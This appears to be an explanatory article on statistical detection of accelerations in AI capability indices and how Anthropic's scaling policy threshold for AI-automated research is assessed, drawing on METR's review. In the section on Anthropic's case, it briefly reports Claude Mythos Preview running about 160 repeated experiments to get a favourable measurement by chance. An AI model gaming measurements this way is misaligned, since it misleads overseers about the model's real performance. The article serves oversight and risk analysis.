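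A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Requiring two detectors to agree raises the share of alarms that are real from 21% to 38%. Requiring three raises it to 60%, but the three together would catch only 73% of real breaks. Two methods applied to the same scores aren't independent, because the same noisy reading can trigger both.

The base rate of real breaks is the hardest number to find. If the arrival of reasoning models was the only real break in the fifteen quarters from 2023 to September 2026, the rate is 7% a quarter. But one event in fifteen quarters is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 32%, so the table shows the result for several base rates.

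### Breaks that the analysis hides

Most of these remedies make it harder to declare a break, which raises the chance of missing a real one. On the thirteen ECI records, the difference between the velocities before and after GPT-5 Pro has a standard error of about 2.6 points a year. With the date fixed in advance, a test at the 5% level would detect a true acceleration of 30% about a quarter of the time, one of 50% about 60% of the time, and a doubling almost always. Searching for the date or correcting for many metrics lowers all these detection rates.

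Smoothing can also hide real changes. A moving average over nine checkpoints turns a jump of 18 points into a ramp that climbs 2 points per checkpoint. If a score rises by 12 points for only three checkpoints, the smoothed series never rises by more than 4. Smoothing can cause false alarms as well, because neighbouring averages share eight of their nine readings, which gives even independent errors an autocorrelation of 0.89. Smoothed curves are fine for charts, but the test should use the raw readings.

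Averaging over tasks can similarly hide a large change in one of them. A 30-point gain on one of 40 benchmarks raises the average by only 0.75 points, so a dangerous skill needs its own time series.

When a test finds no break, the analyst should report how large a break it could have found. To estimate this, the analyst adds an acceleration of a chosen size to the fitted single line, adds noise like that in the real series, runs the complete test with all its corrections, and repeats the process a few thousand times. For the thirteen records, with the date fixed in advance and independent errors, an acceleration has to reach about 64%, a rise from 12.7 to about 21 points a year, before the test detects it four times out of five. A result of "no break detected" is therefore compatible with a considerable change. Detecting smaller accelerations requires more readings, a longer span or less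 noise in each score.

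## From a detected break to a decision

One safety commitment in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, depends on how fast AI is improving. It concerns a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. To apply the commitment, Anthropic has to look for a break in a series with very few points and then work out whether AI caused the break.

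### The threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives the wording then in force. A model crosses the threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost.
- It dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research.

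Anthropic also describes the second condition as compressing two years of progress into one. Only acceleration that AI causes counts, because hiring people or buying chips can also speed up a company's progress but doesn't start a feedback loop. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before the acceleration becomes extreme.

A newer version of the policy took effect in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The second is that the speedup is "plausibly attributable" to automated research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

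This wording requires faster progress but less proof of its cause. Suppose progress averaged 10 points a year before AI began helping, with one long stretch at 12, and has now reached 21. The current rate is 2.1 times the earlier average but only 1.75 times the rate during the fastest stretch.

Anthropic first checks whether overall progress has sped up. If it hasn't, Anthropic reasons, AI can't have accelerated it. This reasoning holds only if everything else stays the same. If new ideas became harder to find and progress without AI fell to 60% of its old pace, AI could multiply that pace by 1.67 and the trend would still look straight. A real acceleration can also go undetected in a short series, as with the thirteen ECI records.

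### A private index and three possible breaks

By April Anthropic had few other measurements left. Mythos Preview had passed the highest human thresholds on most of the company's automated research tasks, so those tasks no longer showed how far the model was from the policy's threshold. Staff surveys were weak evidence too. Anthropic's February Risk Report had relied on one, and METR (2026) reviewed that report. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because of the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

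The new measurement is a private version of the ECI, called the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It combines about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets, so AECI scores cannot be compared with public ECI scores.

To build the series, Anthropic keeps only record-setting Claude models and uses each one's best result across settings. It then calculates a slope ratio from two fitted lines, much as Ho and colleagues did. It tried splitting the series at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

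An invented series shows how one model can produce such a wide range. Suppose the index rises by 1 point a month and the last four record-setting models come out two months apart. The first three score 100, 102 and 104, exactly on the trend, and the newest scores 110 instead of 106.

| Split placed at | Models in the later part | Slope ratio | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model just before the newest | 2 | 3.0 | ±1.4 |
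| Two models before the newest | 3 | 2.0 | ±0.7 |
| Three models before the newest | 4 | 1.6 | ±0.4 |

The margins assume that each score has noise of 1 point and that the earlier slope is known exactly. If the newest model had scored 108, the ratios would be 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3. A 2-point error in one score can therefore change whether progress seems to have doubled.

Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The resulting error bars are probably too narrow because these samples overlap so much. If the score were a simple average, the refitted scores would vary only half as much as scores from entirely new sets of benchmarks. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty.

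Anthropic also repeated the analysis at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model would have looked like a break at the time. This is a sensible test for false alarms, but a company has few past releases to run it on. Even if ten releases had produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 26%.

### Anthropic's case against an AI-caused doubling

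Anthropic accepted that its progress had accelerated but concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was that staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one optimisation task it ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a favourable measurement by chance. One of the 18 staff surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

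Anthropic gave four further reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling.

**Human researchers made the advances.** Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they said they had received no significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence but also the hardest to check, because Anthropic kept the details confidential, though it told outside reviewers more. The interviews could also miss a speed-up spread over many small tasks, such as quicker debugging, because nobody would name those as the source of a breakthrough.

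**The rise up to Mythos Preview reflects work done with earlier models**, so it can't show what Mythos Preview contributes. Staff started using the model widely only on 24 February, six weeks before the system card came out. This argument is correct about timing but gives little reassurance, because if weaker models had already doubled the pace, a stronger one would presumably cross the threshold too. The delay also means this measurement will always detect a feedback loop late, after the effect has shown up in a later model.

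**Progress rises less than productivity.** Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. According to Anthropic, doubling progress through higher productivity would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold.

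Cotra's estimate is much lower. Progress comes from training models with more computing power and from better methods. If computing power provides a third of the growth and keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If it provides half, they have to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that speedup, or 4- to 9-fold. As easy ideas run out, keeping up the new pace takes a larger gain, perhaps 10-fold.

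Suppose progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. The assumed requirement for a doubling then determines how much any productivity gain speeds up progress:

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Speed-up from a 4-fold gain | Speed-up from a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold (Cotra, after some months at the faster pace) | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4-fold (Cotra's lowest figure) | 2.0 | 3.5 |

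In April the argument held under every assumption except the last. It was weaker by November, when Cotra cited informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a 12-fold gain.

The staff estimates may be too high, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helped as much as it would if employees did everything four times as fast. Output counts are no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

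In the first weeks, staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. Anthropic acknowledges that it mainly checked positive claims. Checking only claims of large effects can reveal effects that were exaggerated, but not ones that were overlooked.

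Together these reasons made an AI-caused doubling unlikely in April, though the most convincing one depends on evidence that outsiders could not examine.

### Did the change last?

In April nobody could tell whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. In the invented series, suppose the index goes back to rising 1 point a month after the jump to 110. With the split at the model just before the jump, the slope ratio falls from 3.0 to 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 as three more models arrive. If the rate of progress had tripled, the ratio would stay at 3.0. A more direct check is to fit a line only to models from the jump onwards, which would give a ratio of 1.0 for a one-off jump and 3.0 for the faster trend.

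The estimates for real models have fallen and then risen slightly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model put the ratio at about 1.7, and its late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with the same rate before and after it. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, which is hard to explain if the trend had returned to its old pace.

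This comparison is fair only if it uses the same kind of date for both kinds of model. Mythos Preview was in wide internal use 42 days before its announcement. If an analyst dated older models by release and the newest by internal use, a gain of 19 points over 12 months would appear to take 10.6 months, and progress would look 13% faster.

Anthropic's own conclusion also moved closer to a doubling of research speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the August Risk Report described AI as making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was a speedup just below 2x. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely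 too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold should be crossed while the risk is still low.

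### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published this review on 5 November with its larger assessment of how much AI research at Anthropic had accelerated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and holding about fifteen interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

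METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If we treat this interval as a rough probability range, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The data are good evidence of some acceleration, but they aren't precise enough to show whether the growth rate more than doubled.

The estimate also depends on METR's analysis choices. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, a range the 95% interval doesn't fully cover. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

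Splitting the public ECI records after GPT-5 Pro, also in October 2025, gave a similar ratio, 1.37, which noise could easily have produced. The AECI includes Epoch AI's scores, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, the evidence for an acceleration is stronger for Anthropic than for the whole industry.

METR's overall judgement that the pace has roughly doubled also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the material METR saw but could not describe. Publishing this material might not have settled the argument, since METR notes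 that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR also disclosed possible threats to its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected to find.

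The most important objection is that the AECI covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how well a speedup on them carries over to other work. More of Anthropic's benchmarks are also reaching their ceilings. METR adds that the historical rate may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio calculated from it.

### What caused the acceleration?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An input that keeps growing at its old rate can explain continued progress, but it can't explain an acceleration unless its effect is delayed. METR's other reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders have much less evidence about the cause than about the acceleration.

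METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. If a growing share went to capabilities, they could have improved faster even though total computing power stayed on trend.

The 80% figure leads to different answers under the two versions of the policy. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI provides 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.72. April's wording counts only acceleration caused by AI, so at that share the overall ratio would have to reach 2.25, more than METR measured. Under July's wording, an overall doubling that is plausibly due to AI may be enough. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the July threshold "has already been crossed". In its early November filing for a stock-market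 listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Comparing progress with the past also differs from comparing it with a world without AI, the comparison Anthropic used in its August report. Suppose progress has risen from 10 points a year to 19, a slope ratio of 1.9. If other improvements would have raised it to 12 without AI, AI has multiplied it by 1.6. If ideas have become harder to find and progress would have fallen to 8 without AI, AI has multiplied it by 2.4. A company could estimate the rate without AI by randomly withholding AI help from some research tasks, although short experiments would not capture benefits that build up over months.

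A combined trend can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year so far in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

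The same thing can happen on a capability frontier. If one developer gains 10 points a year, and another starts 5 points behind but gains 15, the second takes the lead after a year. The frontier's velocity then rises from 10 to 15, although neither developer has changed pace. This can affect METR's series for all developers, but not its series for Anthropic alone.

### Acting before the answer is certain

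A cut-off of 2 works poorly for a noisy estimate, because even if progress has truly doubled, an unbiased estimate will fall below 2 about half the time. METR's interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.33. With that error, the cut-off would have to be about 1.6 to catch a true doubling nine times out of ten, and an unchanged trend would exceed it about 4% of the time. Since Anthropic uses the measurement to rule out an AI-driven acceleration, a missed doubling matters more at this stage than a false alarm that leads to further investigation.

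The right response depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that progress has crossed the threshold, F the cost of responding needlessly, and M the cost of failing to respond when it has. The expected cost of responding is (1 − p)F and that of not responding is pM, so responding is better when p is greater than F/(F + M). Here are three responses with invented costs:

| Response | Cost if needless (F) | Cost of omitting it when needed (M) | Worthwhile when p exceeds |
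|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent measurement on harder tests | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| An outside review with full access | 3 | 30 | 9% |
| A pause before the next training run | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Suppose there is a 40% chance that progress has doubled and, if it has, a 75% chance that AI is the main cause. Then p is 30%, which justifies the first two responses but not the pause. If the harm from failing to pause when needed were 400 instead of 100, the pause would become worthwhile once p reached 20%. People who agree about the slope ratio can therefore still disagree about what to do. They may also be affected differently, since a needless pause would mainly hurt the company, while the public would bear much of the harm from a missed feedback loop.

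Under Anthropic's current policy, crossing a threshold does not automatically determine the response. The company has to address whether it has crossed one, but it also judges the overall risk and whether its safeguards are sufficient. This flexibility makes sense when a model can cross an early threshold safely. It also lets the company reinterpret an inconvenient estimate, so it would help to decide in advance which responses follow from which probabilities.

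Waiting for more data is also risky. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that the speed-up could lead to further speed-up, although AI would have to help researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace as ideas get harder to find. If progress is twice as fast as before, a company that waits three months for another model to confirm the trend will have waited through as much progress as used to take six months.
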